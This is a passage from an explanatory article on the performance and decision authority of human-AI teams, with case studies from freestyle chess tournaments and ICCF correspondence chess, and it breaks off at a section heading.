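# Human-AI teams: how stable they are and who makes the decisions

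## What is compared, and what decision authority means

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that produce a single joint result, such as a chess move, a quiz answer, a computer program or a diagnosis. People form such teams in the hope that the partners make different mistakes and can catch each other's. This hope predates modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared the judgement of clinicians with the output of statistical formulas. He expected the formulas to do better on the whole, but allowed for one kind of exception, the "broken leg" case. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning can correct the prediction. Research on human-AI teams still largely examines how often people correctly identify such exceptions and how often they see one where there is none.

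The term "human-AI team" covers very different arrangements. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers into five types of team and questioned whether findings carry over from one type to another. In one study they cite, a person and an AI system check faces at the door of a restricted building. In another, two people and an AI fly a reconnaissance mission and take photographs. To interpret a result about one of these teams, a reader needs to know what the team was compared with and who made which decisions.

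### Why the comparison needs three arms

An experimenter can measure how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone (the same or a comparable system, with no human input during the task), and how well they do together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses these scores to define two outcomes. A team achieves augmentation when it does better than the human alone, and synergy when it does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Much other work, including *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), calls synergy "complementarity".

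A study without an AI-alone arm can show augmentation but not synergy. Suppose that doctors diagnose 80 of 100 cases correctly on their own and 86 with the help of an AI system. The team shows synergy if the system alone would have got 83 right, but it does worse than the system alone if the system would have got 90. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore limited their meta-analysis of 106 experiments to studies that reported scores for the humans alone, the AI alone and the two together. They noted that experiments with generative AI tended to leave out the AI-alone arm.

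Augmentation can still be the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because the practical alternative to the team is then the unaided human. A hospital may also reasonably accept a slightly lower average if the doctor prevents a few disastrous errors. But augmentation does not prove that adding a human improves on the machine alone. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, an article about the meta-analysis, Vaccaro observes that organisations tend to overestimate the systems they already have. The article suggests randomised tests of humans alone, AI alone and the two together.

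### Four powers within one task

Decision authority is the power to make a given decision within the joint task. One partner rarely holds all of it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) ties authority to particular actions. For example, an AI agent acting as a critic may point out a problem in a research project but have no right to stop the work.

Decision authority can be divided into four powers. The first is to propose options, the second is to choose among them, and the third is to override, which means reversing or halting someone else's choice. The fourth is to decide who decides, which means assigning the other three powers and changing that assignment later. In a radiology department, a program might mark suspicious areas on a scan, a radiologist might write the diagnosis, a senior colleague might have the right to reverse it, and management might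 decide which scans go through the program. Zheng and colleagues treat a change in the rules as another action that someone needs authority to take. This fourth power is easy to miss in an experiment because the experimenter often holds it and uses it before the participants arrive.

Zheng and colleagues describe two research systems that both keep "a human in the loop" but differ in what the human can decide. In Co-Scientist, AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, and human scientists choose which ones go on to laboratory tests. In AutoResearchClaw, AI agents may carry a project from stage to stage on their own, and a human at designated checkpoints can only let the work proceed or hold it up. Doshi and Moore (2025), in *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor*, use a coarser division in which one partner is the decision-maker for a task and the other a contributor, and they grade the possible mixtures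 on a scale of 20 levels.

People also give up the power to choose in two different ways, which *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) separated in a quiz tournament. Delegation means letting the AI act without first seeing what it will do, so the player has to judge how reliable the AI generally is on the kind of question that is coming. Adoption means accepting an AI suggestion after seeing it. In that case the AI has only proposed an answer, and the player can judge that answer along with any explanation that comes with it.

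Both can go wrong through over-reliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong, or under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. When people have seen the AI's suggestion, the rate of each error depends on which cases it is measured against. Gor and colleagues measure over-reliance as a share of the questions that human players had right at first, and under-reliance as a share of those they had wrong when an AI teammate had given the correct answer. A low rate of one error can therefore do more damage than a high rate of the other if there are more questions on which it could occur.

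### Formal and effective authority

Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, whether it comes from a rule, a contract or the design of the software. Effective authority belongs to whoever actually determines the choice. The distinction comes from economics, where Aghion and Tirole (1997) call effective authority "real" in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. One of their examples is a thesis jury, whose external members have the right to reject a thesis. If they take no interest until the thesis is finished, they have too little time to form their own judgement and usually accept it, so the decision is in effect made before the jury meets, even though the jury has the formal authority.

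Aghion and Tirole turn this into a small model. A superior has the right to pick a project. She learns enough to judge the options with probability E, and her subordinate does so with probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project she prefers. If she is not, she accepts the subordinate's proposal, because their interests partly overlap and choosing blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate therefore determines the choice with probability (1 − E) × e, although the superior keeps the right to decide. If the superior is informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 90%, the subordinate determines 72% of the choices and the superior 20%. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and no project is chosen. Overload and urgency both give the subordinate more effective authority, because they leave the superior less able to learn about the options herself.

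A person who supervises a fast AI system is in much the same position as Aghion and Tirole's superior. The problem is worse, though, because the superior knows when she is uninformed, and someone reading a fluent, confident recommendation may not. Zheng and colleagues count human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually reverse the recommendation. They add that a partner who controls which options are considered can shape a decision without any right to make it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes an "approver" role, in which the system consults the user only after failures or before risky steps, and lists disengagement and "meaningless approvals" as the problem to solve in that role.

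*From Tool to Agent* (2026) describes several combinations already found in workplaces. Clinicians kept the final decision and described the AI as in the background. Other workers had to explain to customers a decision that the system had made. In a third group, the professional formally decided, but the organisation expected them to start from the system's recommendation. People's impressions of who is in charge can also shift. *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (2026), which concerns AI in care, describes participants who were wary of systems that seemed to reinterpret their stated wishes, even where a human kept formal control. This is evidence about perceived authority, but to establish effective authority, one has to look at whose answer prevails when the partners disagree.

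### The arithmetic of the final say

The same disagreements determine whether a team can beat its AI member. Suppose a human and an AI first judge 100 cases separately. Both are right in 74, only the AI is right in 16, only the human is right in 6, and neither is right in 4. The AI alone scores 74 + 16 = 90, and the human alone scores 74 + 6 = 80. The human then sees the AI's answers and makes the final decisions. If she keeps every answer they agree on, and nobody finds the right answer where both began wrong, the team scores 74 plus however many she decides correctly of the 22 cases where only one of them was right.

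| Split cases settled correctly, of 22 | Team's score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 74 to 79 | Worse than the human alone |
| 6 | 80 | Level with the human alone |
| 7 to 15 | 81 to 89 | Augmentation without synergy |
| 16 | 90 | Augmentation; level with the AI alone |
| 17 to 22 | 91 to 96 | Synergy |

If she decides 12 of the 22 split cases correctly, the team scores 86, which is six points more than she would score alone and four fewer than the AI would. Following the AI every time would get 16 of them right, so she must get more than 16 right for the team to beat the AI. Tossing a coin for each split case would get 11 right on average, for an average team score of 85.

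The arithmetic looks less favorable when we count overrulings. The team starts from the AI's score of 90, gains a point each time she rightly overrules the AI, and loses one each time she wrongly overrules it. She has only 6 chances to gain a point and 16 to lose one. If she catches all six of the AI errors she could catch, the team still beats the AI with up to five wrong overrulings; if she catches three, it does so with up to two. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove the general rule in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* As long as the final decision never departs from an answer both partners share, the team beats the AI exactly when right overrulings outnumber wrong ones, and it beats the human exactly when the human rightly adopts the AI's answer more often than wrongly.

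One of the clinical data sets they analyse resembles the invented example. Radiologists classified knee scans, first alone and then after seeing the output of a simulated AI system. The radiologists were right 76% of the time alone, the AI was right 80% of the time, and the final decisions were right 77% of the time. When only the radiologist was right, the radiologist kept the original answer in 202 of 223 cases. When only the AI was right, the radiologist switched to its answer in 46 of 284. The radiologists therefore settled 248 of these 507 split cases correctly, while always deferring to the AI would have settled 284 correctly. Their own first answer prevailed in 440 of the 507, which means that they held effective as well as formal authority, but they under-relied on the AI and the team was less accurate as a result.

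Accuracy alone does not determine how much synergy is possible. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the human in 80, but the human is right only where the AI is also right, no way of choosing between their answers can be more accurate than the AI alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reaches the same general conclusion, that gains depend on how the partners' errors are correlated, and finds that current models do not naturally meet the conditions for gains on a range of forecasting tasks. Even when the errors differ, a gain requires knowing whose answer to trust. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the AI alone was right on 65.3% of 3,957 items, and committees of people were right on a further 12.7% that the AI got wrong, so choosing perfectly between them would have given 78.0%. The methods tested did not consistently produce a gain.

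Discussion can also lead a team to the right answer when both partners began wrong, for instance when a mistaken suggestion reminds somebody of it. If this happens in two of the four cases in the example where both were wrong, the team needs to settle only 15 disagreements correctly for synergy, instead of 17. In Gor and colleagues' quiz, the teams reached the right answer in 5.5% of cases where neither the players nor the AI had it at first. At least one partner began with the right answer 81.2% of the time, so choosing perfectly between the first answers would have given 81.2% accuracy. The teams' final answers were right slightly more often, 81.7% of the time. Teams can also end up wrong when both partners began right. In a data set on bowel lesions that Campagner and colleagues include, this happened to endoscopists with AI support in 173 cases, while they ended up right in 245 of the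 1,371 cases where both had begun wrong.

### Two kinds of stability

Stability of advantage means that a team keeps outperforming the AI alone as the AI improves. Stability of roles means that each partner keeps making the same kinds of decisions over time. The second does not guarantee the first, since a human can keep the final say even after the team stops outperforming the AI alone.

The arithmetic shows why that does not follow. Suppose the human in the example settles 17 of the 22 split cases correctly, so that the team leads the AI by 91 to 90. A better version of the AI then scores 95. Both partners are now right in 78 cases, only the AI in 17, only the human in 2, and neither in 3. The human still has the final say and still settles about 77% of split cases correctly, which is now 15 of 19. The team therefore scores 93, two points more than before but two points less than the AI,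 although the roles have not changed. She would have to settle at least 18 of the 19 correctly to regain the lead.

The reverse can also happen. A person who used to check every answer may start to delegate the types of case that the AI handles reliably and spend the time saved on the others, which may keep the team ahead. Zheng and colleagues expect good arrangements to shift towards broader delegation as evidence of reliability builds up, and back towards human review after repeated failures. Hughes and Habli quote a definition that goes further and makes roles that adapt during the work part of what a human-AI team is. On that view, a shift of authority is not a sign of failure, though it makes it harder to tell which arrangement produced the result.

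How long a team exists limits what anyone can learn about either kind of stability. Hughes and Habli distinguish ad hoc teams, which disband after one event, from long-term teams. They also distinguish leadership that one member holds throughout from leadership that rotates or that several members share at once. Researchers who observe a team for an hour in a laboratory can see whether roles change within that hour, but little else. By contrast, freestyle chess, which let players consult engines (programs that play chess or analyse positions) during the game, ran for years while the engines grew stronger.

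A record of roles also has to be detailed enough to show a change. In *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, a review of 134 papers, Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) describe the distribution of agency by its locus (who mainly holds control), its dynamics (how control shifts over time) and its granularity (the level of the work at which a partner exercises control). A radiologist may sign every report for ten years but alter fewer of the program's findings each year. Her formal role has stayed the same. Whether her effective role has changed depends on why she alters fewer findings, and her signatures would be the same whether the program was making fewer mistakes or she had stopped looking.

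## Freestyle chess: human-engine teams against engines, 2005 to 2014

Chess has a longer record of human-AI teams than most kinds of work, and the record is more exact because every game leaves a list of moves and a result. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls asking what would happen if human and machine played as partners instead. He tried it in 1998 against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain. Each player had an hour per game and could consult an engine, and they drew the match 3–3. Kasparov called the format Advanced Chess, and León hosted it every year until 2002.

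Advanced Chess put one elite player on each side, with equal computers. Freestyle chess dropped those restrictions and let a team have any number of people, engines and machines. ChessBase's *Freestyle Blitz Tournament August 7* gives the rules of an early blitz event, which required every team to have a human leader, even if a single program chose all the moves. These rules gave formal authority to a person. From 2005 to 2008 the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight larger events, known as the PAL/CSS tournaments, which the German magazine Computer-Schach und Spiele ran on the internet server Playchess.

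Arno Nickel, a grandmaster of correspondence chess (played slowly, at a distance), competed in the series and reported on it. In *Freestyle* (2008), he writes that people had assumed the human was in charge in Advanced Chess, but in freestyle it was no longer clear whether the human or the engine was. Whether the player or the engine had the better judgement depended on the position, and their roles changed accordingly.

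### The 2005 tournament and the remark about process

The first PAL/CSS tournament produced the best-known result in freestyle chess. Its main stage had 43 entrants, including grandmasters with engines and two versions of Hydra, a chess computer that the sponsor was developing with special-purpose hardware. Most people expected Hydra to win. According to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005), the 16-processor version played without human involvement and scored 3.5 out of 8. The 32-processor version, with human intervention, scored 4. An unknown entry called ZackS scored 6.5, one point ahead of everyone else.

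ZackS then won the final 2.5–1.5 against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) adds that Dobrov was working with a colleague rated above 2600. The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, whose American ratings of 1685 and 1381 are ordinary for club players. On the Elo scale that chess uses, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and these two were rated roughly a thousand points below their opponents.

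They explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They had three home computers, the fastest of which was mid-range, and relied mainly on two engines, Shredder and Fritz. For each move they picked candidates, usually three or fewer, from their own experience or from moves on which the engines agreed. Each man then analysed different lines. When one of them found a strong continuation, they looked at it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They considered it one of their strengths that they knew how each engine evaluated particular types of position. They also tried to look beyond the engines' search depth, because an engine can misjudge a position when the decisive event lies just past that depth (the "horizon effect").

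In their one win in the final, much of this happened before the game. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of engine games on the server, and the pair chose an early move because they thought it would lead Dobrov into the line they had prepared. They could not see him, but they could see his clock, and when he began to take two or three minutes a move, they concluded that he was out of his preparation. At move 23 the humans held effective as well as formal authority. Nearly every engine ranked the same quiet pawn move first, but the pair played a queen move because they thought it would force Dobrov to misplace his own queen.

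*Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* quotes his general lesson that "Weak human + machine + better process" had beaten a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, a strong human with a machine and a worse process. This fairly describes what happened that June, but there is very little evidence for it as a general rule, because the main stage lasted eight games and the lesson is based on a winner picked out from 43 entrants after the fact. Hydra's developers also said they had installed the 32-processor version two days before the start and had not fully tested it.

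ZackS's later results were more modest. The team scored 4.5 out of 9 in the final of the fifth tournament, in March 2007. A rating list in Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) ranks it 33rd of 118 entrants, with a score of 57.7% over 65 games. That is a good result for two club players, but their process gave them no lasting lead once other teams had developed their own.

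### What the human partner did

Humans did much of their work before the first move. Engines usually begin from an opening book, a stored tree of moves that they play without calculating, and a strong team kept its book up to date for years. Nelson Hernandez helped build the opening book for the team Cato the Younger, runner-up in the fifth tournament, but took no part in the games. The team says in Nickel's *Freestyle Chess* (2007) that its opening book was meant to reach the middle of the game with an even or slightly better position. From there the team's leader, Anson Williams, who had no chess rating, could work with the engines.

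During the game the human directed the analysis. Dagh Nielsen, a Danish mathematician who won the fifth tournament as the only human on his team, ran two copies of the engine Rybka. A four-core machine followed the single best line as deeply as it could. A slower machine compared the best two, three or four moves, so he could see how many alternatives were worth checking. Nielsen preferred one engine to several because an engine's output needed interpreting, and he had learned which lines Rybka neglected and which positions it misjudged. The Czech team Etaoin Shrdlu, which tied for third, used about five engines, relying mainly on Rybka and using the others for ideas.

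The human also had to manage the clock and choose a move when the engines recommended different ones. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014), which reports on a later tournament, adds that the human had to choose between moves the engines rated as equal. Such positions are common, and a player who understands the structure of the position can choose without going against the engines' evaluations.

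In terms of the four powers, the engines proposed most of the moves, and the human chose among them and could override them. The human also decided how much weight to give each engine and could change this from move to move. None of these accounts gives a count of how often the player departed from the engine's first choice, so it is harder to judge who had authority in practice.

Chess strength seems to have mattered less than these skills. In his 2008 survey of the first seven champions, Nickel credits all of them with good opening books and advanced knowledge of engines, but only three of the seven winning entries included a player with an international title. Two of those three wins were by Vasik Rajlich, who wrote Rybka. Nickel also credits all seven with strong hardware, though this overstates how powerful the ZackS computers were.

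### Engines playing alone

Freestyle began just as engines were overtaking the best humans. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the crossing to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. The highest human rating at that time was Kasparov's 2851. The comparison is rough because engine ratings come mostly from games against other engines, but freestyle players could now partner with a home computer program that could beat nearly any grandmaster.

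The first six PAL/CSS tournaments let entrants leave an engine to play automatically, which provides a rough comparison group of AI playing alone. Automatic engines did very well in the main stages. ChessBase reports that an unknown player called Vvarkey, using Rybka, won the main stage of the second tournament in 2006 with 7.5 out of 8. ChessBase's *Fall of the favourites* reports that another Rybka, entered as Nebula, won the fourth with 6.5. A 32-processor machine called Mission Control won the sixth in 2007.

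None of the three won the final that followed. The main stages paired players at short notice, but a final was a small all-play-all event in which everyone knew their opponents in advance and had time to prepare. The team Flyingfatman used that time against Mission Control in the first game of its final. It steered the engine into a sharp, heavily studied opening, then played a fairly new move that took it out of its book. The engine kept playing quickly. White's attack depended on a sacrifice at move 30, which was still too far ahead for the engine's search to reach at move 24. By the time the search reached it, two or three moves later, the game was lost. When another opponent tried the same opening in round seven, Mission Control chose a different 17th move and drew. It finished sixth of ten.

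The final of the second tournament came closest to comparing the same engine with and without a human. *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2006) reports that a team built around Hydra came first, Rajlich playing with Rybka second, and Rybka playing unassisted third. A one-place difference in a single final is weak evidence, but it agrees with the results of the other finals.

The organisers also changed the conditions as the series went on. The second tournament gave each side 45 minutes plus five seconds a move, and the engines did well. The organisers then restored the earlier limit of 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move so that, according to Nickel, humans could play a more constructive role against the pure engines. From the seventh tournament they banned automatic play, mainly because of engine crashes and lost connections. A person now had to enter every move by hand, but could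 still copy the engine's choice each time.

Some entrants switched between team play and letting an engine play automatically. Both players who had qualified for the fifth final with an automatic engine switched to team play for the final, where one tied for third and the other came last. Flyingfatman made the same switch during the sixth main stage, after six rounds as an engine. In the sixth final, the international master Dennis Breder played two of his nine games as a team, let the engine play the other seven, and still tied for second. A strong opening book and a lucky win on time may each explain part of that result.

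### Regan's comparison of move quality

Results in short tournaments depend on pairings and luck, so Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, looked at the quality of the moves instead. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses Stockfish 4, an engine released in August 2013, to evaluate the games to a fixed depth. It groups them into performances of at least 100 moves, each usually consisting of one entrant's games in one event. Regan compared 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments with 425 from international computer competitions of the same years and 424 from CEGT, a series of long test matches between engines.

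Regan used three measures. The first is the percentage of moves that match the judge's own choice. The second is the average error per move, which is how much worse the chosen move is than the best one by the judge's evaluation. The third is the same error scaled to account for one side's lead, because human players, and to a slightly lesser extent engines, make larger errors when one side is ahead. He left out positions in which either side led by more than the equivalent of three pawns.

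The freestyle entries were far ahead on move-matching. If the groups did not differ, each would supply about half of the best performances, but freestyle supplied 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures, it supplied slightly less than half.

These results can both be true. Suppose one player matches the judge on 65 moves in 100 and loses a tenth of a pawn on each of the other 35, for an average error of 0.035 pawns per move. A second player matches on only 60 moves but loses 0.08 pawns on each of the other 40, for an average of 0.032. The first player finds the judge's move more often but has a slightly larger average error. It is hard to tell which measure better predicts winning, since many small inaccuracies don't change the result and one large one can lose the game.

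Regan traces freestyle's weaker showing on the error measures to the CEGT matches, where the engines did better than in all the other computer events of those years. CEGT engines also had two hours for their first 40 moves, while the freestyle limits Regan lists allowed between 70 and 110 minutes, even if the player saved no time for the rest of the game. More time usually means better play, so it may explain some of the difference.

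Stockfish 4, the engine Regan used as the judge, spent at most about 20 seconds on most moves, less than the players had. He argues only that it remains sensitive to the overall quality of play. An earlier version of the study used Rybka 3, which may have favoured teams that had consulted Rybka. Stockfish 4 largely removes that problem, since only an ancestor of it existed during the PAL/CSS years. When Regan added engines from the five years after the series ended, freestyle kept its lead in move-matching and moved towards parity on the other measures. He considers that wider comparison biased against freestyle, because the newer programs were stronger than any the teams could have used.

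Another weakness is that his freestyle group includes all the PAL/CSS tournaments, six of which admitted automatic engines. Some of the 850 performances are therefore by engines playing alone, which blurs the difference the study was meant to measure.

### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

Rybka dominated from 2007 to 2010, but by 2014 Houdini, Komodo and Stockfish had taken over. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) describes the three exchanging the lead in the main engine championship within about 18 months. Stockfish was free, so anybody could use one of the strongest chess players in the world.

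That February, 30 invited players began a round-robin freestyle tournament on the InfinityChess server, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds a move. The director, Nickel, wrote a report after 18 of the 29 rounds that contains the most useful count of teams against engines from this period. Before each round, entrants could choose to play as a team or let an engine run with a prepared opening book. Sixteen always played as teams and two always ran engines. Of the other twelve, nine usually played as teams but ran an engine when they had other obligations, and three usually ran engines but occasionally played as teams.

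Teams had met engines in 96 games. They had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, which gave them 53.5 points to 42.5, or 55.7%. But White moves first and has an advantage, and the teams had had White more often. Nickel's figures can be broken down by colour:

| Teams playing | Games | Won | Drawn | Lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 64.8% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44.0% |
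| Both colours, as played | 96 | 24 | 59 | 13 | 55.7% |
| Both colours, weighted equally | | | | | 54.4% |

With equal shares of White and Black, the teams would have scored about 54.4%, a lead worth some 30 rating points. If the games are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 5.7 percentage points, so the true figure could lie between just under 49% and about 60%, a range that includes an even score. If the same pattern had continued through all 29 rounds, there would have been roughly 158 such games and a margin of about 4.4 points, equal to the teams' lead over an even score. Even the complete tournament would therefore probably have been too short to show whether the teams were stronger than the engines.

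Twenty of the teams' 24 wins came with White, and Nickel concludes that their advantage lay mainly in exploiting a good opening and almost vanished without one. This fits the finals of 2006 and 2007, where preparation contributed much to the results. Part of the human contribution therefore came before the games began. The automatic engines also used opening books made by people, so the tournament compared teams with human help during the game to engines with human help only beforehand.

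The teams' results also varied with the engine they faced. They scored 38.5 out of 66 (about 58%) against Stockfish, Houdini and Komodo combined, and 15 out of 30 in their other games, against Cryptic, a private engine that two entrants in Abu Dhabi ran on powerful machines. The numbers are too small to show that Cryptic was harder to beat, but a team's lead over the engines in this tournament was partly a lead over engines on weaker hardware. Teams often had extra hardware too, since participants typically ran two computers for analysis. Nickel lists the use of several machines among the possible advantages of a team. A fairer test would have given both sides the same equipment and drawn lots each round to decide who played with a human.

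Alvin Alcala, who came second, gained from knowing that he faced a machine. In Ang's *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (2014), he explains how he prepared for Akhtar, an automatic engine that another player, Takker, had already beaten in round 5. Alcala chose a blocked opening that he thought engines handled badly, and although Akhtar soon varied from the earlier game, he could still follow the same plan. He won slowly, improving his pieces behind the locked pawns before he broke through. A human opponent could have learned from the first defeat and chosen a different opening.

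The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014) gives the final standings. Intagrand, a team of four led by Anson Williams, who had also played in the PAL/CSS series, won with 20.5 points out of 29. Alcala, playing as Maximus, scored 19.5, and Regina_H.Milch was third with 19. The table ranks entrants regardless of the mode they used in each round, so a high place does not measure how much a human added to an engine.

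### Errors of hand and of trust

A human partner also had disadvantages. Nickel lists slower operation, misreadings and the time that a group needs to coordinate, while an automatic engine calculates without interruption, on its opponent's time as well as its own. Juan Molina, another participant, reviewed the games for *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (2014) and found five in which a blunder had clearly changed the result. Two were mouse slips, a third was another input mistake, and an engine bug caused one of the others. He listed ten more games in which an error or an early resignation had distorted a position that was not yet clearly decided. Such errors mattered more because about two games in three were drawn.

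A round 9 game between two teams, which Nickel analyses at length, shows a less visible drawback. William Fuller, playing as Takker, had White against Erdogan Günes, playing as Erdo. At move 34 Günes could give check with his queen and continue his attack, or exchange pieces and head for an ending. Several engines rated both moves at or near zero, which means a draw. After three and a half minutes Günes chose the exchanges and reached an equal ending, although the check would have won.

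The win depended on sacrificing a rook for passed pawns, which paid off only about ten moves later. In tests after the game, on an ordinary four-core computer, Stockfish needed three minutes to find the check. Komodo needed about seven minutes, and Houdini took 80 minutes to show even a minimal advantage for Black. But when the testers entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the rook sacrifice within half a minute and evaluated the position as clearly winning after another half minute. Günes had enough time to do the same, but he needed to suspect that the engine's evaluation of zero was wrong and enter those moves himself.

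Nickel's explanation is that Günes trusted the engines too much. Günes had full formal authority, since he could play any legal move and no rule required him to follow a program. But on Nickel's account, the evaluation on his screen determined his choice in practice, because it showed the two moves as equal and gave him no reason to look further. This over-reliance was hard to catch because no partner had suggested the right move for him to reject. His opponent, Fuller, saw the danger while Günes was thinking. Fuller was running Komodo, noticed that it was examining the queen check, and understood how strong the move was, as he told people after the game.

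## Correspondence chess: what the human adds once engines rarely lose

In correspondence chess, the players are in different places and have days to think about each move. They once sent their moves by post and now mostly enter them on a web server. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, lets players use engines, and under the rules of ICCF (2026) every rated event must now allow them. The standard limit is 50 days for each ten moves. The server counts only whole days, so a reply within 24 hours uses none of a player's time. Players can leave engines running for days, search databases of millions of games, and look up any position with seven or fewer pieces in a tablebase, which gives the result with perfect play.

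A person still has to decide on every move, so the human has formal authority. Each entrant is officially a human-AI team, and the federation does not enter engines on their own for comparison, unlike the early freestyle tournaments, which did. Its results can therefore show whether some teams beat others, but not directly whether a team beats its own engine.

### The disappearance of decisive games

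Winning margins in correspondence finals have shrunk. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. The winner in ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* scored 11 points out of 16 with six wins, and the winner in ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final* scored 9.5 with three.

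| Final | Played | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24th | 2009–2011 | One champion, with six wins |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | One champion, with three wins |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | Three joint champions |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | One champion on tiebreak, with two wins |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | Ten joint champions |
| 34th | Since December 2024 | 54% of games finished by August 2026, all draws |

The 32nd final had 17 players and 136 games, of which 119 were drawn. *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023), a magazine article by the new champion, gives the full results. Most of the 17 decisive games had little to do with good chess. Steffen Bock lost 13 of his 16 games, and according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), he seems to have forfeited nearly all his games, since they stopped abruptly in satisfactory positions.

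Only four of the 120 games that did not involve Bock had a winner. In one, Edwards beat Miroslav Michalek because of what Edwards calls a clerical error, apparently a wrongly entered move. The Spectator mentions only one of the other three, Sergey Osipov's win over Thomas Schwetlick, which it counts as an ordinary decisive game.

The clerical error also decided the title. Edwards, Osipov and two others each finished with 9 points and two wins, and all four had beaten Bock. The tiebreak added the final scores of the opponents each player had beaten to half the scores of those he had drawn with. Edwards's other win was against Michalek, who finished with 8 points, while the other three had each beaten someone who finished with 7.5. This put Edwards ahead by 68.25 to 68. If Michalek had drawn that game, Edwards would have finished half a point behind the other three, who would still have been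 tied after the tiebreak.

The next final ended with ten joint champions, because the federation treats players as equal if they are still level after all the tiebreaks. In the 34th, which began on 20 December 2024, 54% of the games had finished by 23 August 2026. Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, adds that all of them were "unfortunately" draws. The remaining games could still produce a winner, since hard-fought games may take longer. But the last 38 games to finish in the 32nd final were all draws, which gives little reason to expect many decisive ones.

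### What Edwards found that engines had missed

Edwards argues that human work still matters, and his best examples come from before the 32nd final. In a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, the players reached a position where a standard opening book gave only one move for White, castling. The engines of the time also ranked it first because it kept an extra pawn. Edwards saw that castling led to an ending in which Black could block the dark squares and draw. He had prepared 21.Rb5, a rook move that led to a different ending, which he won 56 moves later. The engines could not search far enough ahead to distinguish the two endings, but he could judge them by their type.

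In a 2017 game against Evgeny Lobanov, Edwards prepared a bishop move that appeared to lose a knight. He says engines still rejected it after days of analysis, and he suspects that they do little analysis of lines that look lost early on. When he entered the next moves himself, up to a bishop sacrifice at move 16, the engines evaluated the position as winning for White. He had written a book about that type of sacrifice, which probably helped him suspect that the first evaluation was wrong. Günes needed the same suspicion in the 2014 freestyle game that he failed to win.

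In both cases, a human correctly overruled an engine. But Edwards chose them from a long career, and he attributes his win over Lobanov partly to Russian players' lack of powerful hardware. He also says both games predate neural-network engines, which learn from data how to evaluate positions. When he later checked his old games with such engines, he found serious errors in almost all of them.

The game against Osipov, from the 32nd final, is a better test of what the human still contributed. Edwards chose an opening that would fix the pawns in place and leave room for slow manoeuvres. He wanted to force Osipov to advance a pawn on the b-file step by step to b3, after which Edwards expected to break through on the other side of the board. His engines were little help in choosing the route. During one long sequence, they gave more than a dozen candidates the same evaluation on every move,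 even with five days or more of analysis per move. He decided where the pieces should go and used the engines to test the details.

After 37 moves of manoeuvring, Osipov advanced the pawn to b5. Edwards thought he could force it one square further, but calculated that this would take more than 50 moves. Under the rules, a game is a draw if 50 moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, so he tried another plan. The game ended in a draw after 119 moves. The Spectator reports that Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win it.

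The engines may well have been unable to find the plan, since they rated the moves that advanced it the same as those that did not. The plan's effect on White's chances is less clear. Osipov never reached the position that Edwards considered a simple win, and the draw is consistent with the engines' evaluation that the choice hardly mattered. Edwards also credits the defence to Osipov rather than to his computer, so any human contributions on the two sides may have cancelled each other out.

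Edwards insists that the best players do not hand over "move making authority" to their computers. He thinks it foolish to play an engine's first choice automatically when several moves have nearly the same evaluation. But his account also shows how little authority the player has left in practice. He gave up his favourite defence as Black because it risked a loss against engine-assisted opponents. In three of his games with Black in the final, he says, the computer "was permitted to find the draw", because White had chosen lines where the draw was easy to find. The human chose the opening and could overrule the engine, but the engine determined most of the later play.

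In his 2023 article for the magazine, he declares that there is still a role for humanity. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, which he published the same year, is more cautious and suggests that the "remaining main human hope" may be long manoeuvres in positions with a fixed pawn structure, as in the Osipov game. Such manoeuvring had won him a game against Trygve Hagen in an earlier semi-final, but it was not enough to beat Osipov.

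### What near-universal draws can hide

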